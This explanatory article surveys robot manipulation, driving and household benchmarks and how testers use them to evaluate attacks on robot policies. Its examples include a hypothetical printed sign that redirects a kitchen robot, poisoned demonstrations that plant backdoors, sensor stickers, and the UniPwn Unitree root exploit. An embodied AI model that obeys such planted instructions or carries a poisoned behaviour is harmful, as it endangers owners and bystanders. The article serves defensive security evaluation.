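# Public benchmarks for robot manipulation, driving and household tasks, and their use in security evaluation

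## What robot simulators, datasets and benchmarks are

Robot simulators, datasets and benchmarks are public resources that researchers use to train and test the programs that control robots and self-driving cars. Such a program is usually called a policy. It turns what the machine senses, and any instructions it is given, into actions. Many current policies are neural networks that learned from examples or by trial and error. Nobody can tell from their code how they will behave, so researchers run them many times and count how often they succeed.

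Six well-known resources are CARLA for driving, AI2-THOR and ALFRED for household tasks, LIBERO and Open X-Embodiment mainly for robot arms, and Safety Gym for machines that must avoid hazards while they learn. Their developers built them to measure skill or learning, and security researchers have since used them to test whether an attacker can make a policy fail or do harm. People loosely call all six "benchmarks", but they differ in ways that matter a lot when drawing security conclusions from a test.

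### Simulators, datasets and benchmarks

A simulator is a program that takes an action from a policy, computes what happens next in a virtual world, and returns new sensor readings. In *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), a client program sends steering, acceleration and braking commands to a server, which moves the traffic and returns camera images and other measurements. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) works in much the same way indoors. It has 120 virtual kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms where an agent can open a microwave or slice a loaf of bread. After each action, the game engine returns an image and a list of the states of the objects in the room, then waits for the next command.

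Researchers use simulation partly to avoid the expense and danger of working with real robots. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that operating even one robotic car takes significant funds and staff, and that some scenarios, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Kolve and colleagues add that a robot in training may damage itself or its surroundings, and that many learning methods need thousands of attempts.

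A simulator alone does not define success. The figures in the "Benchmarks" section of the AI2-THOR paper are running speeds, 70 actions per second on one processor thread and 240 on eight. Dosovitskiy and colleagues set driving tests in CARLA that required a car to reach a destination in time, but the rules, which let cars ignore speed limits and traffic lights, were specific to their experiment. Other teams use different setups. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls CARLA a standard platform, but its experiments use version 0.9.15 and six town maps, while the 2017 release had two. Saying that a policy was tested "in CARLA" therefore does not specify the version, the map, the traffic or what counted as failure.

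A dataset is a collection of recordings. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one that holds more than a million recorded runs by 22 types of real robot. If a policy moves the gripper left where the recorded robot moved right, the dataset does not show what would have happened next. O'Neill and colleagues therefore had to run 3,600 separate trials on six physical robots to find out how often their own policies succeeded.

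A benchmark consists of fixed tasks, a split between training and test data, a protocol for running the test, and a score. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which runs inside AI2-THOR, has all four. It contains 25,743 written instructions for household jobs such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Its protocol keeps some rooms out of the training data, stops any attempt that goes past 1,000 steps or 10 failed actions, and counts the tasks that are complete at the end. The choice of split alone can change the score. One of the paper's early policies completed 4.0% of the test tasks in rooms it had trained in and 0.4% in new rooms, where people completed 91%.

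The protocol matters just as much. *AgentSpec* (2026) used seven ALFRED tasks, allowed 200 steps, and gave the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. This is a reasonable way to compare agents with one another with few resources, but the scores are not comparable with those from the original test, even though both are called ALFRED.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is also a benchmark, built on a simulator called Robosuite. Its 130 tasks are designed to study lifelong learning, meaning how well a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Safety Gym is another benchmark suite, with its own simulated environments and a recommended scoring method.

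### One episode, from camera image to goal test

An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or timeout. In one of LIBERO's groups of ten tasks, for example, every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, so the policy has to pick the right one using the location given in the instruction.

The simulator first sets up the scene. A task file lists the objects and the area of the table where each may start, so the bowl's starting position can vary slightly between episodes. The policy then receives a camera image, readings from the arm's joints and gripper, and the instruction.

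The model computes an action from these inputs. For a robot arm, the action is often a list of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it is open. For their experiments, O'Neill and colleagues converted recordings from different robots to this format. They warn that the alignment is coarse, because the numbers may be positions on one robot and speeds on another, so the same list can produce very different motions.

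A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. RT-2, one of the models in the Open X-Embodiment experiments, was built from a model trained on images and text from the web. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, so that an action becomes a short string of whole numbers, and trained the model to produce that string as if it were text. Software then converts the numbers into movements of the robot arm. The policies in the Open X-Embodiment experiments ran between three and ten times a second, depending on the robot.

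The simulator then moves the arm, its physics engine calculates any contact with the bowl, and the policy receives a new image. This loop repeats until the goal is met or time runs out. In LIBERO the goal is a short logical formula, here On(bowl, plate), and the simulator ends the episode as soon as the formula is true. Liu and colleagues capped episodes at 600 steps. ALFRED's test is slightly different because it checks only the state of the room after the last action.

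Each episode thus yields a 1 or a 0, and the success rate is the average:

success rate = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g is 1 for an episode that meets the goal test, 0 for one that does not, and N is the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task, so a single episode moves a task's score by five percentage points.

The formula also determines what the score leaves out. On(bowl, plate) covers only one bowl and one plate, so an arm that sweeps the other bowl onto the floor and then completes the task would still score 1. This hardly matters for a study of learning, but a security tester may care more about the broken bowl than the finished task.

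### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

LIBERO's policies learn from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. People recorded 50 demonstrations for each task by steering the simulated arm. During training, the computer gives the policy what the robot had sensed up to each moment in a recording, compares the policy's action with the one the person took, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference.

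The same comparison can serve as a test, called an open-loop test. The policy's predicted actions are compared with the recorded ones but never carried out, so the next image always comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it senses next. The bowl episode and a drive through CARLA are both closed-loop. O'Neill and colleagues' trials were also closed-loop but used physical robots, so a closed-loop test doesn't have to be simulated.

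Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results for the same policy. Suppose the policy places the gripper a centimetre too far to the left. In an open-loop test, this is a small error at one moment, and the next image still comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the gripper may miss the rim of the bowl, and the next image then shows a scene that appears in none of the demonstrations. However, the policy may also correct its course in a closed-loop test, so that the prediction error doesn't affect the outcome.

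ALFRED has a test that falls between the two. Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent along the expert's recorded path up to some step in the task, then let the policy perform that step alone. In familiar rooms, one of their policies scored 85% at heating an object when it started from the right place. On whole tasks, where earlier mistakes could affect later steps, the best of these policies scored 2.1%. Both scores include a penalty for taking longer than the expert. Testing an attack on a policy raises the same problem. An experiment may show that an altered image changes the predicted action at one moment, but only a closed-loop test shows whether that change leads to a physical failure, such as a dropped bowl.

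### Safety, security and natural variation

In this field's older benchmarks, "safety" concerns harm that occurs without an adversary. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind Safety Gym, uses "safety" to mean reducing or avoiding harm, which in practice means keeping a system away from hazards. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward and will sometimes try something dangerous along the way. Safety Gym records a number called a cost, separate from the reward, whenever the program breaks a safety constraint. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), also describes agents that respect safety constraints while training.

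Security concerns harm or failure that someone tries to cause. An attacker may alter a road sign so that a car misreads it, feed false signals to a sensor, or plant training examples that make a robot misbehave when a certain object is in view. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that this is worse in a robot than in a chatbot because a corrupted observation or a compromised controller can end in physical injury.

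Papers do not use "safety" and "security" consistently. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers, and a large part of it covers deliberate attacks, which fall under security by the definitions above. The word in a title is a poor guide, and it is better to check whether the experiment included an adversary.

An attack differs from natural variation in that someone chooses the change in order to cause failure. The change itself, whether in lighting, layout, wording or pose, may look exactly the same in both cases. Benchmarks contain plenty of natural variation. CARLA launched with 18 combinations of light and weather, Safety Gym shuffles its layout at the start of every episode, and ALFRED includes unfamiliar rooms.

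A good average success rate under natural variation is weak evidence of security. If a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes under each of nine lighting settings and always fails under a tenth, its success rate averaged equally over all ten is 81%. An attacker who controls the lamp will choose the tenth setting every time, reducing the success rate to zero. Natural variation also affects attacks, since their success depends on pose, viewpoint, lighting and the arrangement of objects, as Liu, Chen and colleagues note. For example, a sticker that fools a camera from one angle may fail from another.

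### The six resources compared

The table gives sizes as the original papers reported them.

| Resource | Year | Built for | Data | Simulated or real | Size | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (simulator) | 2017 | Developing, training and validating urban driving systems | Camera images, depth, vehicle and traffic measurements | Simulated | 2 towns, 18 light and weather combinations | No single score; the 2017 tests counted arrivals in time |
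| AI2-THOR (simulator) | 2017 | Visual AI that learns by interacting with objects | First-person images and object states | Simulated | 120 rooms | No task score |
| ALFRED (benchmark) | 2019 | Turning written instructions and vision into household actions | Instructions, images and demonstrations | Simulated, in AI2-THOR | 25,743 instructions, 8,055 demonstrations | Finished tasks, and the share of goal conditions met |
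| Safety Gym (benchmark) | 2019 | Reinforcement learning under safety constraints | Experience generated during training | Simulated | 18 environments, plus 9 for debugging | Task reward and, separately, the cost of broken constraints |
| LIBERO (benchmark) | 2023 | Lifelong learning of robot-arm tasks | Images, robot states, instructions and demonstrations | Simulated | 130 tasks, 50 demonstrations each | Episodes that meet the goal test |
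| Open X-Embodiment (dataset) | 2023 | Training one policy on data from many robots | Recorded observations and actions, many with instructions | Real | Over 1 million recorded runs, 22 robot types | No score; success rates come from separate robot trials |

None of the six resources was designed around an attacker. Safety Gym comes closest because it counts harm separately from success, but it places hazards at random rather than having an opponent choose them. Anyone who runs a security test on these resources has to define the attacker's goal, what the attacker can alter, and how to tell whether the attack succeeded.

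Li and colleagues' table of attacks on machine vision lists CARLA as a test bed for at least five entries from 2024 and 2025. All five target an object classifier, an object detector or a tracker, which is one part of a driving system. Such an experiment can show that the software failed to recognise a car or lost track of it. A closed-loop test of the whole driving policy, which CARLA can also run, is needed to show whether the self-driving vehicle would then have crashed.

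## State the attack and check that the benchmark can represent it

A security experiment has to test a specific claim, such as "a visitor who tapes a sign to the kitchen wall can make this robot throw away a mug". The question "is this robot secure?" is too broad to test, because the answer depends on who is attacking and what they can reach. A tester narrows the question by writing a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have.

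Results are hard to compare when threat models differ, and a claim that one model is "safer" than another means little unless it names the attack. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents built on language models (not specifically robots) and found inconsistent threat models and incompatible metrics. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Part of the reason may be that the four benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and a model that ignores hidden instructions may still carry out an openly harmful request.

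### A threat model for a kitchen robot

Suppose a household robot has a camera and a policy that can read text. Its owner asks it to rinse a mug and put it in the coffee maker, a task in ALFRED. A visitor has put up a printed sign with an instruction to put the mug in the bin. Before running any episodes, the tester has to settle five things.

The first is the attacker's goal. The visitor wants the mug in the bin, which makes this a targeted attack. An untargeted attack would count as successful whenever the mug failed to reach the coffee maker, and ALFRED's early policies failed in more than nine of ten attempts even without an attacker.

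The next part of the attack to state is the attacker's knowledge. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels. A black-box attacker can talk to the robot, move objects around it and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker also knows something about the robot's design, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights or training data. A system-level attacker may reach network links, passwords or the messages between the robot's parts. The visitor is a black-box attacker who knows the robot's make but nothing about its software.

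Liu, Guo and colleagues take the point of entry to be the first boundary the attacker crosses, however far the damage later spreads. If the camera and text recognition read the sign correctly and the robot obeys it, the robot's mistake is to treat the sign as an order from its owner. If the visitor instead prints a pattern that makes the vision system mistake the bin for the coffee maker, the robot's observation is wrong. Both attacks need one sheet of paper and put the mug in the bin, but the first calls for a rule about whose orders count and the second for more robust vision.

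The budget here is one A4 sheet with at most ten words, put up before the task starts, with no rehearsal on the robot.

The last item is the outcome that counts, because the visitor cares only about where the mug ends up. A robot can accept the request on the sign, write it into its plan, produce a matching action and still fail to get the mug into the bin, perhaps because it can't open the lid. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that studies overestimate the risk when they count a robot's failure to refuse as a successful physical attack.

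The full claim might then be: "A visitor with no access to the robot's software, using one A4 sheet with at most ten words, makes the robot put the mug in the bin in more than half of episodes." The tester should repeat the same episodes with a blank sheet in the same place. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the words caused the failure or the paper blocked the robot's view.

ALFRED cannot test this claim without changes. Its goal test for this job checks for a clean mug in the coffee maker, so the tester has to write a second test for a mug in the bin. The tester also has to add the sign to the room and check that the letters are legible in the camera image. Most importantly, the policy has to receive that image. In the *AgentSpec* experiments, the agent worked from a list of nearby objects, so it would not have received the words on a sign. An attack success rate of 0% in that set-up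 would not show whether the agent obeys signs.

### Where an attacker can get in

The same check applies to every other point of entry. Liu, Guo and colleagues list twelve places where an attack on a robot can start, and sort 58 published attacks by the places they involve. The table covers the main entry points. Its third column describes a typical simulator before a tester extends it.

| Entry point | Example of an attack | Does the simulator contain it? | Attacks, out of 58 |
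|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model files | Planting demonstrations that teach a hidden behaviour | No, but it can run the resulting policy | 16 |
| Sensors | Putting up a sticker that fools the camera, or aiming a laser at a distance sensor | Images, yes; optics and electronics, only in simplified form | 29 |
| Instructions | Wording a request so that the robot accepts a dangerous task | Yes, if the benchmark uses written instructions | 15 |
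| Scene text | Putting up a sign that the robot obeys | Only if someone adds it | 10 |
| Memory | Saving a false note that the robot later retrieves | Rarely | 2 |
| Middleware and network | Forging messages between the robot's programs | No | 6 |
| Motors and stop functions | Altering motor commands or freezing the arm | Idealised motors, yes; firmware, no | 5 |

The counts overlap because one attack can involve several parts of a system, including some that it affects only later. BadRobot, for example, starts from a malicious request but also counts under reasoning, planning and the interface that turns plans into actions. The action interface and the sensors each appear in 29 records, but the action interface's count overstates how often attackers start there.

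Attacks on training data and model files happen before the simulator starts. A tester can alter some of LIBERO's demonstrations, train a policy on them and run it as usual. A tester can also run a tampered model file the same way. The simulator will show what the planted behaviour does, but it doesn't model the website that hosted the file or a person's decision to trust it.

Instructions are the easiest to change because they are just text. However, benchmarks usually treat whoever gives the instruction as an authorized user, so a test of harmful wording doesn't show how an unauthorized person could give the instruction in the first place.

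Attacks on sensors are harder to represent. Editing the pixels of a simulated image takes a few lines of code, but a real sticker also has to work despite glare, distance and the camera's automatic exposure. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists common simulator assumptions: calibrated sensors, bounded noise, fixed delays, motors that follow commands exactly, simplified contact and episodes that reset completely. Each assumption can remove something an attacker might use. A test with fixed delays, for instance, cannot show what happens when someone floods the robot's network and the camera images arrive half a second late.

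The complete reset is a particular problem for attacks on memory. A false note that a robot saves on Monday may not affect its behavior until Thursday, and a benchmark that wipes everything between episodes would delete the note before it had any effect.

Middleware is software that passes messages between a robot's programs, such as the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS). CARLA's client and server also exchange messages, but that link connects the researcher's program to the simulator and does not imitate a car's wiring. A tester can connect real middleware to a simulator, but then the target is in the added software, and the benchmark's name on the results is a bit misleading.

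To test an attack on the motors, a tester can change the seven numbers that a policy sends to a simulated arm. But the simulation leaves out the motor controller's software, and Liu, Guo and colleagues note that simulation often idealises safety stops too.

### A flaw that a simulated policy test would miss

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in four Unitree robots: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how it works. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth messages are encrypted, but Unitree had written the keys into the firmware, and Makris had posted them online in July. Anyone in Bluetooth range could use the keys to pass as an authorised user and enter commands in place of a Wi-Fi name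 or password. When the robot next tried to connect, it ran those commands as root, with full control of its operating system. NIST's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists the four models as sharing the affected firmware.

The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted the robot, but they warned that an infected robot could find and take over others nearby. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

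Suppose a G1 runs a policy that ignores every printed sign and succeeds in 95% of simulated episodes. The policy would score 95% both before and after Unitree repaired the flaw, because the simulator has no Bluetooth set-up, Wi-Fi password or operating system to take over. An attacker with root access may not need to fool the policy, since they could replace it. A tester could simulate the aftermath by substituting the attacker's actions for the policy's. This would help to estimate how much damage a hijacked arm can do, but not how difficult the break-in is, because the test assumes the break-in has already succeeded.

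On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways besides UniPwn to gain root access to a version of the G1, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026). The computer he broke into controls the robot's camera, speaker and motors, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Хакер. One route depended on Unitree's cloud service, which gave out a robot's key without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree fixed this in July. Laflamme also got one compromised robot to attack another automatically, although he tested this on only two robots in the same room.

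### Which attacks have a benchmark

In a July 2026 survey, Liu, Chen and colleagues checked benchmarks against the stages at which an attack can enter. They focus on robots with a world model, a learned component that predicts what would happen after each possible action. The robot first turns its sensor readings into an estimate of the current situation ("state grounding"). It then predicts several futures ("imagination"), picks one ("trajectory evaluation") and acts. The last stage, "agentic extension", covers memory, tools and software updates.

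| Stage | What testers can use now | Reusable security benchmark | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | Poisoning protocols in AttackVLA, a suite of attacks on VLAs | At least partial | Standard limits on how much data an attacker may poison |
| Training and representation | One-off experiments on backdoors | None | Shared collections of backdoored models |
| State grounding | Tests with visual changes and scene text | At least partial | One suite for attacks on several sensors |
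| Imagination | Prediction scores without an attack | None | Tests of predictions under attack |
| Trajectory evaluation | Risky driving scenarios and planning tests | At least partial | Standard attacks on how the robot ranks futures |
| Execution and feedback | Safety Gym and similar suites | At least partial | Tests of poisoned feedback and recovery time |
| Agentic extension | Hazardous instructions and memory attacks | At least partial | Long tests of poisoned memory and tools |

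"At least partial" can mean very little. Safety Gym counts towards the execution stage because it records harm, even though it has no attacker.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identify three gaps. No benchmark checks a world model's predictions under attack, so a defence might restore the right actions while the model still mispredicts how objects move. Attacks on training and on feedback lack shared tests, which makes the published results hard to compare. Finally, no public benchmark measures how often a world model used as a robot's safety checker approves an action that turns out to be dangerous. A tester measuring this has to state whether the rate is a share of approved episodes or of all episodes. For example, if the checker approves 80 of 100 attacked episodes and 8 of those 80 end in a collision, the rate is 10% of approved episodes but 8% of all episodes.

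The comparison with Liu, Guo and colleagues is useful because they count attacks, and a popular attack may have no shared test. Training data and model files appear in 16 of their 58 records, yet the training stage has no reusable benchmark. The two surveys roughly agree on memory. Liu, Guo and colleagues found only 2 attacks on it, and the other survey found some tests but none that run for long enough.

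The papers differ most on networks. Liu, Guo and colleagues treat middleware and networks as a separate entry point and call it a weak spot, with 6 attacks and only 2 defences. Liu, Chen and colleagues discuss middleware together with memory and tools, so a Bluetooth flaw like UniPwn would probably fall under "agentic extension". The resources in that row test hazardous instructions and poisoned memory, and neither test would find such a flaw. Someone testing a real product should therefore not assume that the row's apparent partial coverage includes the product's network. Feng and colleagues want future benchmarks to include middleware failures in the same environment as attacks on perception and models.

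Neither survey shows which attacks are most likely in practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues say so, and suggest that vision and action attacks are common in the literature partly because they are relatively easy to measure.

### A four-step protocol

Liu, Chen and colleagues also propose a protocol for testing any attack or defence on these systems:

1. State where the attack enters and which property it targets. The kitchen sign enters at state grounding and targets the robot's compliance with its rules.
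2. For every attacked episode, record what the robot predicted, what its safety checker decided and what the robot then did. A policy without a world model or a checker can supply only the last of these.
3. Let the attack adapt to the system, and search over poses, layouts, lighting and the model's uncertainty for conditions in which it works.
4. Keep testing after the attack ends. In the kitchen, this means taking down the sign and checking whether later mugs still go in the bin, then reporting how long detection and recovery took.

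They write that the protocol needs no infrastructure beyond existing benchmarks. This seems right for the first two steps, which mostly change what testers write down, but too optimistic for the fourth. A benchmark that resets the room and the robot's memory after each episode removes the effects this step is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues also warn that counting resets as recoveries overstates how well a robot recovers.

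### Average case and worst case

The third step requires a search because, as the lamp example showed, an average over fixed variations does not measure how a policy performs when an attacker chooses the variation. For example, a policy that always succeeds from 97 of 100 camera positions and always fails from the other 3 has an average success rate of 97% but a worst-case rate of 0%, so an attacker who can choose the position can make it fail every time.

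An attacker who doesn't know the three positions has to look for them. Trying positions in random order without repeats takes about 25 attempts on average. That many failures might attract attention in someone else's kitchen, but nobody would notice them on the attacker's own copy of the robot or in a public simulator. The threat model therefore needs to include how many attempts the attacker gets and where they can make them.

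Random testing can also miss the problem completely. If a tester draws a random position for each of 20 episodes, the number LIBERO's developers used per task, there is a 54% chance of seeing no failures. It takes 99 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Real positions also vary continuously, so a policy might fail somewhere between the 100 positions the tester chose. One physical reason to expect this is that small differences in pose, contact or material can turn a safe action into a hazardous one, as Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*.

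The worst case is informative only if the search stays within what the attacker could do. Any policy that relies on an ordinary camera will score 0% in total darkness, so the tester learns nothing new from a search that allows it. The kitchen visitor cannot move a camera fixed to the robot's head, but may be able to move the mug, which also changes the view. The tester should fix the permitted changes before the search starts and report how many attempts the search made, because a search that finds no failure may have been too short.

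## Choose a manipulation benchmark

For an attack on a robot arm, most testers will start with LIBERO, if only because so many other researchers use it. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 preprints with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. This makes it easy to find a policy with a known clean score. But some attacks need a different benchmark, with longer tasks, a second arm or a room that changes between episodes. The standard scores of LIBERO and its main alternatives count finished tasks and don't measure damage.

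### How LIBERO works

LIBERO was originally a benchmark for lifelong learning. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that could fetch juice from a fridge but no longer can after learning new tasks. It may have forgotten a fact, such as where the juice is, or a skill, such as how to open the fridge.

Three suites have ten tasks each, and each suite varies one thing. In Spatial, which contains the bowl-and-plate tasks described earlier, only the location of the target bowl changes from task to task. In Object, the robot has to pick up and place a different object each time. In Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same and only what the robot has to do changes. The other 100 tasks mix all three kinds of change. Ninety of them are short and serve as pretraining data, and the ten longer ones form the Long suite, which some papers call LIBERO-10.

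In the original protocol, a policy learned the tasks of a suite one after another, and the researchers retested it on the earlier tasks as it went. Let c(k,k) be the success rate on task k just after the policy has learned it, and c(t,k) the success rate on the same task after the policy has gone on to learn task t. Then:

forgetting of task k = average of [c(k,k) − c(t,k)] over all later tasks t

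Liu and colleagues also measured how quickly a policy learned each new task by averaging its success rates at 11 points during training. When they simply retrained one policy on each Goal task in turn, it learned quickly, scoring 0.77, but its success rate on a task later fell by an average of 82 percentage points, a forgetting score of 0.82.

Researchers who rank VLAs on LIBERO no longer train on the tasks in sequence. They fine-tune a model pretrained on large robot datasets on a whole suite, or all four, at once and report the success rate. Liu and colleagues had included joint training only as an upper bound for lifelong learning. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed the now usual procedure of running 50 episodes on each of 40 tasks, or 2,000 per model. The resulting score excludes the 90 short tasks and doesn't measure forgetting.

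A tester can change nearly everything in LIBERO, including the camera images, the instructions and the areas where objects start. In one example task file, the bowl starts somewhere in a square about 5 centimetres across. A tester could move or widen that square, but a policy may fail from an unfamiliar starting position even without an attack. Each ten-task suite has 500 demonstrations, so an attacker who can poison 5% of them can alter 25.

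The Goal suite is especially convenient for testing targeted attacks. Its ten tasks share a scene, so a tester can use the goal test from one task to check whether an attack on another succeeded. For example, if the owner asks the robot to put the bowl on the plate and the attacker wants the bowl in the drawer, the tester can run both goal tests in every episode.

Attacks on wording need more care. Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions with labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in performance. They think their policies used the sentences only to tell the tasks apart. Those were small policies from 2023, and a current VLA may rely more on the words. Still, if a change of wording has no effect, the tester should check that the policy uses the instruction at all, for example by giving it the instruction for another Goal task and seeing whether the arm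 does that task instead.

### What a goal test misses

As the earlier example of the second bowl showed, a goal test ignores any object it doesn't name. It can also fail a robot for a harmless stop. One of LIBERO's tasks is to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it, and its goal test is:

Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer)

The scene also contains a plate. Suppose a tester replaces it with a glass. The table shows how the goal test would score four possible episodes.

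| What the arm does | Score | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the bowl in the drawer and touches nothing else | 1 | None |
| Knocks over the glass, then puts the bowl in the drawer | 1 | Broken glass |
| Stops halfway and holds the bowl until time runs out | 0 | None |
| Throws the bowl across the room | 0 | Broken bowl |

The score can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose a policy with no attacker succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes and never touches the glass. One attack makes the arm swing wide, so that it knocks over the glass in 40 episodes but still succeeds in 95. Another makes the arm freeze every time, so the success rate falls to 0%. The second attack looks worse by success rate, although only the first breaks anything. A factory owner might well care more about the frozen arm, because it stops production, but the evaluator should decide which harm matters more when writing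 the threat model rather than leave it to the goal test.

LIBERO also stops at the moment of success, so it records nothing that happens while the arm moves away from the drawer. A tester who cares about the glass should check that it is upright at every step and keep the simulation running for a few seconds after success. Liu and colleagues give Open, TurnOff, On and In as example predicates, so the tester may have to write a new one for "upright". Safety Gym's separate cost records this kind of harm more systematically.

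### Chains of instructions and copies of real robots

CALVIN gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before its first failure. The score is the average count, from 0 to 5. In the most common version, ABC→D, the policy trains on three table scenes and the test uses a fourth.

If a policy completes each instruction with the same probability p, regardless of what came before, its expected score is:

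p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

If the policy completes each task with probability p = 0.9, it scores about 3.7 and finishes the whole chain 59% of the time. The best score that Jiang and colleagues found for ABC→D, 4.78, corresponds to p of about 0.985.

CALVIN is useful for testing attacks with delayed effects because the scene carries over from one instruction to the next. If an attack makes the arm push a block out of reach during the first instruction, the failure may not appear until the fourth. However, the average score can hide how well an attack works. An attack that always ruins only the fifth instruction lowers a perfect score from 5 to 4, while one that always ruins the first lowers it to 0. Both attacks succeed every time, so the tester should report which instruction the attack targeted and the first one the robot failed.

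A tester can also change CALVIN's images, demonstrations, wording and block positions. During training the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the released test always puts them in the same places, so an attacker could choose awkward positions that still fall inside the training range.

SimplerEnv simulates real robot set-ups, including a small WidowX arm and a Google robot. The WidowX arm has four tasks: stack one cube on another, put a carrot on a plate, put a spoon on a towel and put an eggplant in a basket. Each task has 24 fixed arrangements of objects, so one pass takes 96 episodes. Li, Kang and colleagues made four passes, or 384 episodes per model. With a single pass, one episode changes a task's score by more than four percentage points, which matters when an attack's effect is small.

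Policies tested on SimplerEnv usually learn from recordings of real robots, unlike those tested on LIBERO. For the WidowX arm, the recordings come from the BridgeData V2 dataset. This makes SimplerEnv well suited to testing whether behaviour planted in real recordings appears when the policy runs. But the benchmark's rules don't restrict the training data. A policy trained on simulated demonstrations of the same tasks is a different target, so the tester needs to state which kind of policy they attacked.

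The Google robot's tasks come in two versions, one that matches the real scene and one with many visual variations. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *RLDX-1 Technical Report* that the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 fell from 76.1% on the first to 57.1% on the second. The drop came from natural variation, so a tester should measure it separately before attributing failures to an attack.

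### Varied kitchens and two-armed robots

An attack that works on one table may depend on details of that table. *RoboCasa* (2024) offers more variety, with 100 tasks, 120 kitchen scenes and more than 2,500 objects. Its successor, *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), has 365 tasks, of which 65 need a single skill, such as opening a door, and 300 combine several. The robot is an arm on a wheeled base, and 220 of the tasks require it to move around the kitchen.

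The researchers copied 50 floor plans from homes on the property site Zillow and combined each with 50 styles of appliances and surfaces to make 2,500 kitchens for pretraining. Another ten kitchens use different appliances and textures, so a tester can check whether an attack transfers, for example by designing a sticker in the pretraining kitchens and then trying it in the other ten.

The standard test uses 50 tasks: 18 with a single skill, 16 combined tasks that also appear in the pretraining data, and 16 combined tasks that don't. At 50 episodes per task, the full test takes 2,500 episodes.

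RoboCasa365 is also suitable for testing attacks on training data. It includes 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 pretraining tasks, or 30,000 in total. Poisoning 5% of a LIBERO suite takes 25 demonstrations, which would be less than 0.1% of this larger set, so a tester can see whether an attack still works when its share of the data is tiny. RoboCasa365 also has a second set of demonstrations for fine-tuning, which testers can use to check whether a backdoor survives further training on clean data. It might not, because policies often lose ordinary skills as training continues. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained a policy in four phases, its success rate on single-skill tasks fell from 41.5% after the first phase to 10.6% after the last.

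*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for two-armed robots, with five robots and 50 tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other. Each task has a clean version, called Easy, and a Hard version with random clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table heights. Running all 50 tasks at 100 episodes each takes 5,000 episodes per version. The software can also vary the instructions and generate new demonstrations, so a tester can build the poisoned training set and the scenes that contain the trigger.

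Hard scenes are varied, but the software leaves out clutter that looks similar to the target or has a similar meaning, so as not to confuse the policy. An attacker who wants the robot to pick up the wrong bottle might well put a nearly identical bottle next to the right one. A good score on Hard is therefore weak evidence that a policy would resist such an attack, and a tester has to add the lookalikes by hand.

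### Current scores

The table combines the highest scores that Jiang and colleagues found for their June 2026 audit with those that Kim and colleagues reported in May for RLDX-1, a model from the robotics company RLWRLD. The audit left out policies fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The models' developers reported most of these scores.

| Benchmark and protocol | Highest score in the audit | RLDX-1 |
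|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: Spatial, Object, Goal, Long | 99.8%, 100%, 99.5%, 98.8% (four different models) | 97.8% on average |
| CALVIN: ABC→D | 4.78 of 5 | Not reported |
| SimplerEnv: WidowX | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| RoboCasa: original 2024 tasks | 79.2% | 70.6% |
| RoboCasa365: 50 tasks after joint training | Not in the audit | 32.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0: clean, randomised | 95.8%, 96.1% | Not reported |

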